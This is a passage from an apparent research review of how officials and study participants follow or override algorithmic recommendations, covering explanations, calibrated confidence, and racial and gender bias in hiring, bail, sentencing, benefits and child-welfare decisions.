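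All participants saw the same recommendations, but the researchers varied the explanations. One group saw no explanation, another saw coloured highlighting on words related to the job, such as "research" and "faculty", and a third saw highlighting on words associated with gender, such as "she", "husband" or "engineering". The highlighting accurately showed which words the model used, because the researchers had built two real models that relied on different words but produced the same recommendations for these 14 people.

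Highlighting gendered words made the AI seem much less fair, with an average rating of 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.53 when the highlighted words were relevant to the job. Participants who rated it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who rated it fairest overrode 31%. According to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, overrides were 4.5 percentage points more likely with gendered highlighting than with job-related highlighting.

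The extra overrides did not make people more accurate. They were right 59.5% of the time with no explanation, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance. People who distrusted the AI overrode more of its correct recommendations as well as more of its mistakes.

The explanations did change who was mislabelled. Without explanations, participants wrongly labelled 41.3% of women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 10, while highlighting job-related words widened it. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted labelled more women as professors, including some who were teachers, and more men as teachers, including some who were professors. Spreading errors more fairly may be worthwhile, but participants had not become better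 at spotting mistakes.

The job-related highlighting is more troubling for an agency that wants explanations to reveal discrimination. Both models made the same stereotyped errors, but one looked acceptable because its highlighted words were obviously related to the job. A model can treat groups unequally without using any word or feature that a reader would recognise as gendered. Checking for this requires comparing the model's errors across many people, which an explanation of one person's case doesn't do.

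People do not always override a tool they have a low opinion of. In one experiment, professionals who were told that a tool discriminated followed it as much as a fair one.

### Reasons that an official can verify

The case for explanations is stronger when they make a recommendation easy to verify. Suppose a benefits model flags a claim as suspicious. If the explanation is that the claimant's postcode added 12 points to the score, the caseworker can do little more than judge whether that sounds plausible. If the explanation is that the income on the claim differs from the income in a tax record, she can open both documents and may find within a minute that the figures cover different months.

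*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments on AI explanations. Explanations have sometimes improved decisions, but it is often unclear whether they helped people judge the AI or simply persuaded them to follow a system that was better at the task than they were. In many studies, explanations made people less able to rely on the AI appropriately. They have also made people more confident and raised their opinion of the AI's usefulness without improving their decisions. Experiments have rarely found *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

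Verification works best when the answer already exists and the official can look it up. A judge can confirm that a defendant has the convictions listed in an explanation, but she can't look up whether he will commit another crime. An explanation can therefore help her catch a false record behind a risk score more easily than a bad forecast. Even when checking is easy, people may not fully correct the algorithm. The Greek teachers could count the correct answers on the page, but they still left much of the AI's harsh error uncorrected.

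Language models have made persuasive explanations easy to produce. The AI agent in Anthropic's trial with professional analysts could make a good, honest case for whichever method a coin flip selected, so a good case was no evidence that its method was better than the other. It is unclear how much the arguments added to the effect of the recommendation alone. A language model's stated reasons also may not describe how it reached its answer, whereas the formula for predicting a flat's price is the actual calculation.

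*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* found that people may not read an explanation closely, particularly when the AI agrees with them. A caseworker who already suspects a claimant may therefore never open the tax record that would clear him.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

It can also help to show officials which predictions are more likely to be wrong. If the model's confidence scores are well calibrated, so that predictions with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time, an official can use the scores without understanding how the model works.

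Suppose the patrol officer is 80% sure of her choice of road on every call and is right 80% of the time. The system is right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. If she knows only the system's overall accuracy, she should keep her own choice whenever they disagree, which makes her right on 80 of 100 calls.

Now suppose the system reports 90% confidence in half of the calls and 50% in the other half, and both figures are accurate. When a recommendation with 90% confidence contradicts her, her confidence in her own road should fall to:

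(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

She should switch. When the system reports only 50%, she can ignore it. She will be right in 45 of the 50 calls where it is confident and 40 of the other 50, or 85 in total.

The overconfident officer gains even more. She feels 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time. If she knew only the system's overall accuracy, she would never switch and would be right in 60 of 100 calls. With the confidence figures, she switches in the same situations as her colleague, so she is right in 45 of the first 50 calls and 30 of the rest. Her total of 75 is better than she or the system could do alone, and she reaches it without discovering that she is overconfident.

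This depends on the figures staying accurate in unusual cases, where models are most likely to fail. A system could be calibrated over a year of robberies and still be far too confident on the night of a football match. The officer also has to treat the figure as information about the system's accuracy, which people don't always do. In Stewart and Kukucka's facial recognition experiment, for instance, the confidence scores didn't affect whom participants accused.

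### Raising trust and making it track accuracy

An explanation can improve decisions simply by persuading people to follow a good model more often. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that researchers may mistake this improvement for better judgment. In the earlier example, the patrol officer disagreed with the system 30 times, and the system was right in 20 of those cases. She originally switched to its recommendation 30% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. The table compares this with two hypothetical explanations, one that only persuades her and one that helps her recognise the system's mistakes.

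| Explanation | Switches when the system is right (20 calls) | Switches when the system is wrong (10 calls) | Calls in which she takes the right road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Persuasive | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Helps her spot mistakes | 12 | 1 | 21 |

Both explanations improve her results, but only the last makes her more accurate than the system, which would have been right in 20 of these calls. The persuasive one helps because the system happens to be right more often than she is when they disagree. If it were right in only 10 of the 30 calls, the same increase in switching would reduce her correct choices from 17 to 14. She might report more trust in the system either way, so a force that relied on a trust questionnaire could count the persuasive explanation as a success even if it made her choices worse.

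## How stereotypes affect which predictions are followed

Officials who follow a fair model selectively can still treat two groups differently, as the caseworker with forty families did. The gap can be wider if they also act against people the model didn't flag. Suppose a benefits agency's model flags 20% of claimants in each of two groups for possible fraud. Officials sanction 60% of the flagged claimants in group A and 80% in group B. Acting on their own suspicion, they also sanction 5% of the unflagged claimants in group A and 10% in group B.

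| Per 1,000 claimants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags | 200 | 200 |
| Officials sanction after a flag | 120 | 160 |
| Officials sanction without a flag | 40 | 80 |
| Total sanctions | 160 (16%) | 240 (24%) |

Officials therefore sanction 24% of group B and 16% of group A. Half of the eight-point gap comes from which flags they accept, and the other half comes from sanctions on people the model didn't flag. If the agency allowed sanctions only after a flag, the rates would fall to 16% for group B and 12% for group A, which would halve the gap.

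The overall rate of following, 88% in both groups, would again hide the problem. Officials override the model for 120 of every 1,000 claimants in each group. In group A, 80 of those overrides spare someone the model flagged and 40 punish someone it didn't flag, while in group B, 40 spare someone and 80 punish someone.

Even an agency that counted the two kinds of override separately couldn't be sure that stereotypes were to blame. The flags in group B might rest on stronger evidence, and the gap between the groups may have existed before the model. The model has halved the gap if officials used to sanction 14% of group A and 30% of group B, but it has made no difference if they used to sanction 16% and 24%. To find out whether officials use predictions selectively, researchers need to know what the officials would have decided without them.

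### A teacher's name and a low score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested selective adherence in the Netherlands by asking people to play members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores had proved 95% accurate.

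One teacher scored only 4, but a different teacher always had the worst written evaluation, so anyone who dropped the teacher with the 4 followed the score over the written evaluations. The scenario was inspired by Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record.

Few participants followed the score. In study 1, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% dropped the low-scored teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. About four in five dropped the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Study 2, with 904 people, had similar results (10.8% and 9.5%). Participants showed no special deference to the algorithm, and they gave the supposedly 95% accurate score less weight than the short written evaluations.

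Study 2 also tested whether a stereotype would make people more willing to follow a low score. For about half the participants, the researchers changed the low-scored teacher's surname from a typical Dutch one to El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% of those who saw the Moroccan name dropped her, compared with 8.6% of those who saw a Dutch name.

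That is about 47 people out of 383 compared with 35 out of 409. The p-value is .083, above the usual threshold of .05. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call the result significant because they had predicted its direction and so used a one-sided test, which halves the p-value to .042. This is a legitimate choice, but the result still only barely passes the threshold. When they removed participants who had misread the task, the gap shrank to 9.5% against 7% and was no longer significant.

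The evidence on how people use algorithms is even weaker. The table separates participants by where they thought the score came from, and includes the later study of civil servants.

| Share who dropped the low-scored teacher | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (public), score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Study 2 (public), score from consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 3 (civil servants), score from an algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
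| Study 3 (civil servants), score from consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

The gap in study 2 was only one percentage point when the score came from an algorithm. Nearly all of the overall effect came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat the two gaps as one effect because the difference between them could be due to chance (p = .147). They had expected an algorithm to make the bias worse, but found no sign of that. However, their claim that people follow *algorithms* selectively depends mostly on how participants treated human advice.

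The design also has a problem, because every participant saw scores and the teacher with the lowest score always had the Moroccan name. Some participants may have preferred to drop a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score was. That would be ordinary discrimination, which is just as unfair to her but is unrelated to how people use predictions.

The researchers could have separated the two by leaving out the scores for some participants, or by sometimes giving the Moroccan name to a teacher with an 8. If people follow scores selectively, the gap should be larger with a low score than with no score, and people should give less weight to a high score when it belongs to El Amrani.

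### Civil servants who did the reverse

In February 2021 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, and the effect of the name reversed. Among the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0% dropped the low-scored teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one (p = .02). The civil servants also followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants (4.8% versus 8.6%).

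Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt that professional training had taught civil servants to set prejudice aside, because other research has found discrimination among highly educated officials too. Participants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, particularly since the survey panel had links to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it more likely that participants were reacting to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm that took nationality into account to select families for fraud checks. The government had resigned over the scandal a few weeks earlier, and a third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

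The scandal is a good explanation for the civil servants' wariness of algorithms. The 498 participants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants (6.9% against 8.8%, a difference that could easily be chance). But the article has no similar comparison for the teacher's name, so it is more of a guess that the scandal also reversed the ethnic gap.

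Study 3 differed from study 2 in other ways. The low-scored teacher always had the best written evaluation, whereas in study 2 she sometimes had a mixed one, so dropping her was harder to excuse. The civil servants were also older, and more than 70% of them were men. When the two studies are added together, participants given an algorithm's score dropped the teacher about 6% of the time when she had the Moroccan name and 8% when she had a Dutch one. This total crudely combines two different populations, but it doesn't support the idea that people follow algorithms selectively.

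### Defendants' race and the pull of a risk score

Unlike the Dutch studies, an earlier pair of experiments included a group that decided without any score. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 Americans online to estimate how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, which included each defendant's race. Some participants also saw a risk score from a model that the researchers had trained without using race.

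Both groups judged defendants from the same set of 500, so Green and Chen could measure how far the score moved the average estimate for each defendant. Their measure works like the weight of advice, except that it starts from the average estimate of people who didn't see the score.

When the score was higher than their unaided estimate, participants gave it a weight of 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = .02). When the score was lower, they gave it almost the same weight for both groups, about 0.6. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Green and Chen's work as showing that participants were more influenced by higher scores for black defendants and by lower scores for white defendants, but this experiment supports only the first pattern.

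The effect was also small in practice. A higher score raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, while a lower score lowered them by 14 points for both. The scores improved the accuracy of predictions by a similar proportion for both groups.

The participants' departures from the score look much like the overrides in the benefits agency. Participants matched the score exactly in 41% of cases for both races, so counting matches alone would miss the difference in treatment. They went above the score more often for black defendants (30% of the time, versus 22% for white defendants) and below it more often for white defendants (37%, versus 29% for black defendants).

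However, race had no clear relationship with these departures once Green and Chen adjusted for other facts about defendants. Participants predicted a higher risk than the score did for people with earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, all of which were more common among the black defendants. The model had already taken these into account, so participants were counting them twice, much as investors in Bauer and colleagues' experiment marked borrowers down again for being competitive. People can make this mistake without holding a racial stereotype, but it still affects black defendants more. The extra influence of high scores is better evidence of a response to race itself, because it remained after a similar adjustment.

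In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen then tested five ways of presenting the score, as part of an experiment in which 1,156 people judged defendants. When the score appeared as a plain number and was higher than the unaided estimate, people gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and only 0.12 for white ones. The gap went in the same direction under all five presentations, but in two it could have been due to chance. It was smallest, at 0.07, when people gave their own estimate before seeing the score and then revised it.

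Part of that improvement may come from how the researchers measured it. When people estimated first, the researchers compared their final estimates with their own earlier ones. They compared everyone else's estimates with the average estimate of people who saw no score. If someone's first estimate was already prejudiced, the prejudice wouldn't count as an effect of the score. But a simpler measure also improved: with the plain number, people's estimates relative to the score were 2.3 points higher for black defendants than for white ones, and this gap fell to 0.6 points when they estimated first. The published comparisons don't adjust for criminal records, and 67% of the black defendants in the sample had been arrested before, compared with 38% of the white ones.

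*Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) describes the evidence from online experiments as mixed, because Dressel and Farid had found that race did not influence people's predictions. Green and Chen's participants were all members of the public, and a judge who sees defendants every day may use a score differently.

### Recruiters and lenders with a fair or a discriminatory tool

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a larger experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission. They began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted how well a person would do. In 2023 they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between pairs of these people as employees or borrowers.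 Each professional made twelve choices, and their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

About a third of the professionals had no help. Another third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" tool that used both. The generic tool strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Both tools gave each applicant a grade and showed how each characteristic had contributed to it. Gaudeul and colleagues told users of the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

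The professionals followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one, but they followed neither very often. Even when a tool gave one applicant a grade two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They earned no more than the professionals without a tool, though most would have earned significantly more by always following the tool. They may have followed both tools equally partly because they were paid for good predictions, not for equal treatment.

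This modest influence was enough to change which applicants the professionals favoured. Without a tool, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. Users of the fair tool showed no such preference, while users of the generic tool favoured men. The generic tool also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair tool did not reduce nationality bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the results for the generic tool support that.

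Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether professionals used the tools selectively, having asked them beforehand what kind of applicant they preferred. Italians and Germans, for example, tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount whether they had the fair tool, the generic tool or no tool. The researchers found no evidence for their concern that prejudiced people would treat a fair prediction as a baseline and adjust it more precisely towards the applicants they liked.

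They conclude that people overrode the fair tool to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic tool more often when it shared their preferences. This gives a rather different impression, but the two accounts can both be true, as some invented numbers show. Suppose recruiters who prefer women choose the woman in 58% of mixed pairs, recruiters who prefer men choose her in 48%, and a tool that always recommends the man lowers both figures by eight points.

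| | Chooses the woman without the tool | Chooses the woman with the tool | Follows the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who prefer women | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| Recruiters who prefer men | 48% | 40% | 60% |

The recruiters who prefer men follow the tool more often, which matches the conclusion. But they don't rely on it more, because the tool changed both groups' choices by the same amount and the difference between them is still ten points. If this is what happened in the experiment, the professionals already had their preferences, and the tools neither strengthened nor weakened them.

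The conclusion also attributes the overrides to algorithm aversion, but the experiment could not show this because nobody received the same advice from a person. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) adds that people often go along with a tool's bias when it fits their organisation's norms. This claim is based on the project's interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, who volunteered to take part. They generally saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. This could plausibly explain why a recruiter might accept a tool's preference for men, but we can't tell how common it is from a small group of volunteers.

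### Hiring recommendations that people copied

In a more recent experiment, people adopted a simulated AI's racial bias almost completely, whether or not it matched a stereotype. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 Americans choose which applicants should get a job interview. Each round had five male applicants. Four had résumés that reviewers had rated as similarly good; two of these men were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose two from one racial group and one from the other.

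Participants made their first choices alone. In later rounds, they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. A severely biased AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Some participants chose applicants for well-paid jobs such as construction manager, and others for low-paid ones such as usher. A common American stereotype links white people with high-status jobs, so varying the jobs let Wilson and colleagues compare bias that matched the stereotype with bias that went against it. The table shows how often participants chose two white applicants and one from the other group.

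| Job | No AI | AI recommended only white applicants | AI recommended only non-white applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| High status | 49% | 90% | 9% |
| Low status | 41% | 85% | 14% |

Participants' choices were also close to the recommendations when the bias was milder. In one version, the researchers based the bias on how often real language models had preferred white applicants for the same jobs. For high-status jobs, the recommendations favoured white applicants about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time.

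Favouring white applicants meant giving them two of the three interviews. At the 90% rate, each white applicant therefore had about a 95% chance of an interview and each non-white applicant about 55%. Without the AI, everyone had roughly a 75% chance. The gap is smaller than the 90% figure may suggest, but still very large for equally qualified people. The headline of the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) is a fair description of the result.

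People followed recommendations that went against the stereotype about as readily as those that matched it. For high-status jobs, recommending only white applicants moved their choices by 41 percentage points, and recommending only non-white applicants moved them by 40 points the other way. For low-status jobs, recommendations that went against the stereotype had the larger effect (43 points compared with 28), though there was more room to move in that direction. These results count against the idea that people follow advice selectively, and against the idea that a machine's advice gives them permission to act on their prejudices.

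Wilson and colleagues gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures that link a group with an idea. On average, participants linked white people with high status more readily than they did the other groups. But in an exploratory analysis, neither their test scores nor their stated beliefs helped predict their decisions. Taking the test before choosing applicants seemed to shift decisions about 13 points away from the stereotype, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

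A low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its bias. When it favoured non-white applicants for high-status jobs, the preference for white applicants fell by 45 points even among people who rated its recommendations as poor. People who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched the stereotype, but by 49 points when it went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a familiar bias is easier to notice. If so, people can sometimes become suspicious of advice because it matches a stereotype, as may have happened with the Dutch civil servants.

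The study's design made it easy to copy the AI. The applicants were about equally good, so participants could follow the recommendations without choosing worse applicants, and they had less than a minute for each résumé. The situation resembles Anthropic's trial, in which analysts adopted an agent's choice between two defensible methods. A recruiter who thought one applicant was clearly better might not have followed the AI so readily. Most of the participants had little or no hiring experience, and Wilson and colleagues recommend further research with experienced recruiters.

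### Stereotypes in the person and in the model

A stereotype can enter a decision through the model, the official, or both. In the benefits agency example, officials sanction 16% of group A. Suppose the model wrongly flags extra people in group B, so that it flags 30% of the group instead of 20%. The table shows the share of group B that officials would then sanction.

| | Officials treat group B like group A | Officials are harsher on group B |
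|---|---|---|
| Model flags 20% of group B | 16% | 24% |
| Model flags 30% of group B | 21.5% | 31% |

The model's bias alone creates a gap of 5.5 points between the groups, and the officials' bias alone creates a gap of 8. Together they produce a gap of 15 points, slightly more than the sum, because officials also act on a larger share of the wrong flags. The two biases can also hide each other. If the model flagged only 10% of group B, the harsher officials would sanction 17% of the group, almost the same as in group A. An agency that looked only at the totals might conclude that neither the model nor its staff had a problem.

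Whether an official's stereotypes or the model's bias matters more probably depends on how much other information she has. In the school board experiments, a written evaluation pointed to a different teacher than the score did, and only about one participant in ten followed the score. The recruiters and lenders compared applicants who differed in up to six characteristics, and the tools had a modest effect on their decisions. Wilson and colleagues' participants had equally good applicants and little time, and they copied the AI. These experiments differ in many other ways, but they fit the earlier evidence that people defer more when they have no firm view of their own. If an official has a firm view, her stereotypes are the greater danger and a fair model can only partly correct them, but if she has none, her decisions can reproduce the model's bias almost unchanged.

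An agency that tests only the model for bias will miss bias in how officials use it. To detect that bias, the agency has to compare decisions about people with the same score and similar records, look at harsh and lenient overrides separately, and have some idea of what officials would have decided without the score. The last step matters because, in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, professionals' preferences affected their choices whether or not they had a tool.

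Risk scores could also create disparities even if officials followed them equally for everyone. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) raise the possibility that a risk score makes people care more about reducing risk and less about other goals, such as a defendant's liberty. A group with higher average scores would then lose more from this shift.

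## What records from courts, child welfare, tax and policing show

Officials in real agencies have more at stake than people in experiments. A judge can lose an election over a bad release, and a caseworker who dismisses a model's warning may later learn that a child was hurt. Agency records show that officials often override models, sometimes more for one group than for another. But the records rarely show what an official would have decided without the model, so it is hard to tell whether an override was prejudiced, mistaken or wise.

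### Why unequal overrides don't prove bias

Suppose a model recommends releasing 100 defendants from each of two groups, all with the same risk score. The judge jails anyone who has threatened a witness, but the model has no record of these threats. Ten defendants in group A and twenty in group B have made them. The judge therefore overrides the model twice as often in group B, even though she applies the same rule to both groups.

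Equal override rates can also mislead. If the judge jailed twenty people in each group, her rates would match, but ten of those in group A would be in jail without having threatened anyone. A researcher can adjust for the charge and the criminal record, but not for something that only the people in the courtroom heard.

Courts learn whether defendants are arrested again only if they release them, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge was right to override a model. Suppose the model puts 100 defendants at 30% risk and recommends jail for all of them. The judge releases 40 anyway, and 8 of them (20%) are arrested again. The court's records would fit two explanations. If the model was right about the group as a whole, 22 of the 60 she jailed (about 37%) would also have been arrested, so she chose well. If the model overstated the risk and everyone's was really 20%, she did no better than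 choosing at random.

Rearrest rates can also differ between groups when a judge holds both to the same standard. Suppose she releases everyone whose risk is below 30%, and most of group A are at 5% while most of group B are at 25%. The people she releases from group B will be arrested more often, which makes her look lenient towards them. To test for bias, a researcher would need to compare the people she only just released from each group, but the files don't identify them.

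Researchers can work around some of these problems. Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The defendants whom lenient judges release therefore show how some of those jailed by strict judges might have behaved. Researchers can also compare defendants just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changes, or compare how decisions changed after a reform with how they changed in cases the reform didn't affect. These methods are better at showing how a recommendation affected decisions than at explaining why an official rejected it.

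### A recommendation with no new prediction

Kentucky judges could already hear a defendant's risk level when they set bail. In June 2011, a new law required them to consider it and recommended against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

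A defendant with a score of 13 was labeled moderate risk and received the lenient recommendation, while one with a score of 14 was labeled high risk and did not. After the law, scoring just below this cutoff raised the chance of bail without money by 12.7 percentage points. Before the law, the increase was 6.5 points, partly because the risk label also changed at the cutoff. The difference of 6.2 points is a rough estimate of the recommendation's added effect.

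Some judges may not have heard the risk levels before the law required judges to consider them. Allowing for this, Albright estimates an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail, so the effect raised the rate for borderline cases by 30 to 40%.

The recommendation affected decisions even when judges hardly needed a model to assess the risk. Among people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame for a bad release from judges to whoever designed it. If so, judges could have followed the recommendation more often without trusting the prediction more. They may also have taken the law as a sign of what the legislature wanted.

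Judges were still much less lenient than the law recommended. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4. According to The Intercept (2020), releases without money bail rose by 13 points in the months after the reform, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who first studied the reform, told the site that judges "were going back to their prior ways." Total releases presumably rose less than releases without money bail because some defendants would have paid their bail anyway.

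### Different judges or unequal treatment by one judge

The reform also seemed to help white defendants more. In about 142,000 bail decisions, lenient bail became more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, whom the recommendation didn't cover. The increase was 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, though the two racial groups had received similar treatment before the law. The Intercept attributed the gap to judges interpreting "moderate risk" differently depending on the defendant's race.

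That would be selective adherence, but a racial gap can also appear across a state when every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge works in a rural county and another in a city. Each sees 1,000 defendants with lenient recommendations and follows those recommendations equally often for Black and white defendants.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Share given lenient bail, both groups |
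|---|---|---|---|
| Rural judge | 900 | 100 | 70% |
| City judge | 500 | 500 | 40% |
| Both judges together | 1,400 | 600 | 59% of white and 45% of Black defendants |

The 14-point gap arises because more of the white defendants appear before the judge who follows the recommendation more.

Something similar happened in Kentucky, where fewer than 5% of defendants were Black in over half of the counties, but more than 30% were in a handful. When the analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the reform, the racial gap shrank by about three quarters, and what was left could have been due to chance. Judges who saw a larger share of Black defendants responded less, by about 4 points for each 10-point increase in that share, although this pattern is hard to separate from the difference between rural and urban counties. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson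 and Doleac (2019) likewise attribute most of the growth in racial gaps found by early research on pretrial tools to regional differences in how much judges used the tools.

The Kentucky figures are weak evidence that individual judges followed the recommendation selectively, because the remaining gap of about 2 points is too uncertain to show whether they did. Race could still explain why some judges responded less than others. A judge in a racially mixed county may expect more criticism for a lenient decision and feel less protected by a recommendation. Even if she is equally strict with everyone, her strictness can still keep Black defendants in jail.

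### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts offer better evidence about which recommendations judges reject. In the early 2000s the state added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges could still reject the guidelines' recommendations.

Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores influenced judges. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for a recommendation of a sentence outside jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still overrode 57% of recommendations for a sentence outside jail and 27% of recommendations against such a sentence.

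Among highest-risk defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare black defendants from jail than white defendants. There was no clear difference among low-risk defendants. This resembles the pattern in Green and Chen's online experiment, where high scores influenced participants more when the defendant was black. But the gap could also reflect differences between courts or facts that only the judge knew.

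Across the state, the scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities, though the estimates can't rule out a relative increase of about 12% in black defendants' sentences. But disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the low-risk label, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because they received harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

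A judge who overrides the tool isn't necessarily making an error. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. After judges began using the tool, the likelihood of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points for defendants under 23, relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been about 15 points. Judges may have agreed with the prediction and still thought a young defendant deserved another chance.

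Stevenson and Doleac also asked whether judges rejected the recommendations because they knew more about risk. They built a second risk score from court records and sentencing worksheets, and found no sign that it predicted which recommendations judges rejected. But those sources couldn't capture what a judge might learn from watching a defendant or hearing about his family.

The tool achieved little of what its supporters had hoped for. It didn't reduce the overall use of jail for nonviolent offenders, because judges became more lenient with people who made the cutoff but harsher with those who missed it. Reoffending showed no robust fall, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate in the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened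 sentences for young people.

For sex offenders, the state had designed the tool only to permit longer sentences, but it lowered the chance of incarceration for people convicted of rape by 5 percentage points and shortened sentences by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they worried about the backlash if someone they had released offended again. A low score gave them a second opinion to cite, much as Albright thinks the recommendations did in Kentucky.

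### Whether judges' overrides improve decisions

In one American bail system, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

The average therefore combines two very different groups of judges. Most overrides would be bad if a court allowed them all, but banning them would also prevent the good ones. The algorithm isn't always the better choice, either. In a randomised trial of a pretrial tool, the recommendations didn't make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and letting the algorithm decide alone would have made those decisions less accurate.

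Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, also describes officials at pretrial hearings using the scores unevenly. A court system's overall rate of following the scores is therefore hard to interpret, because it averages officials who use them in very different ways.

### Caseworkers talking about a score

Court records show what judges decided but not what they said to one another about the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect.

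The transcripts cover 207 reports. The county chose at random which teams could see a score from 1 to 20, based on a family's past contact with child welfare and public benefits. The score estimated the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The new report didn't affect the score. Caseworkers discussed each case before looking at the score, so they usually already had a view when they saw it.

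When the score matched the team's view, they accepted it. One said that a low score "sounds about right", and the researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. Middling scores annoyed them. After one difficult discussion they got an 8 and learned nothing from it, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal, which might have helped, but they discussed only the score.

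A score that contradicted them produced the longest discussions, mostly about what was wrong with the score. They argued that:

- it relied too much on history, and so missed recent events such as a divorce;
- it gave too much weight to particular risk factors, such as a parent's drinking;
- it lacked context, such as whether a family was already getting help.

Some of these objections were sound, because a score calculated without the new report can't reflect that a child has just been injured. Others were guesses. Caseworkers had received three hours of training, some admitted they hadn't read the materials, and several wrongly assumed that the score reflected parents' criminal records.

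The best evidence of confirmation bias is that caseworkers raised valid objections to the score when they disagreed with it but not when they agreed. For example, a low score means little if it is low because the family has no history, even when the team has already decided not to investigate. Some of this selectivity is sensible, since a score that matches the team's decision can't change it.

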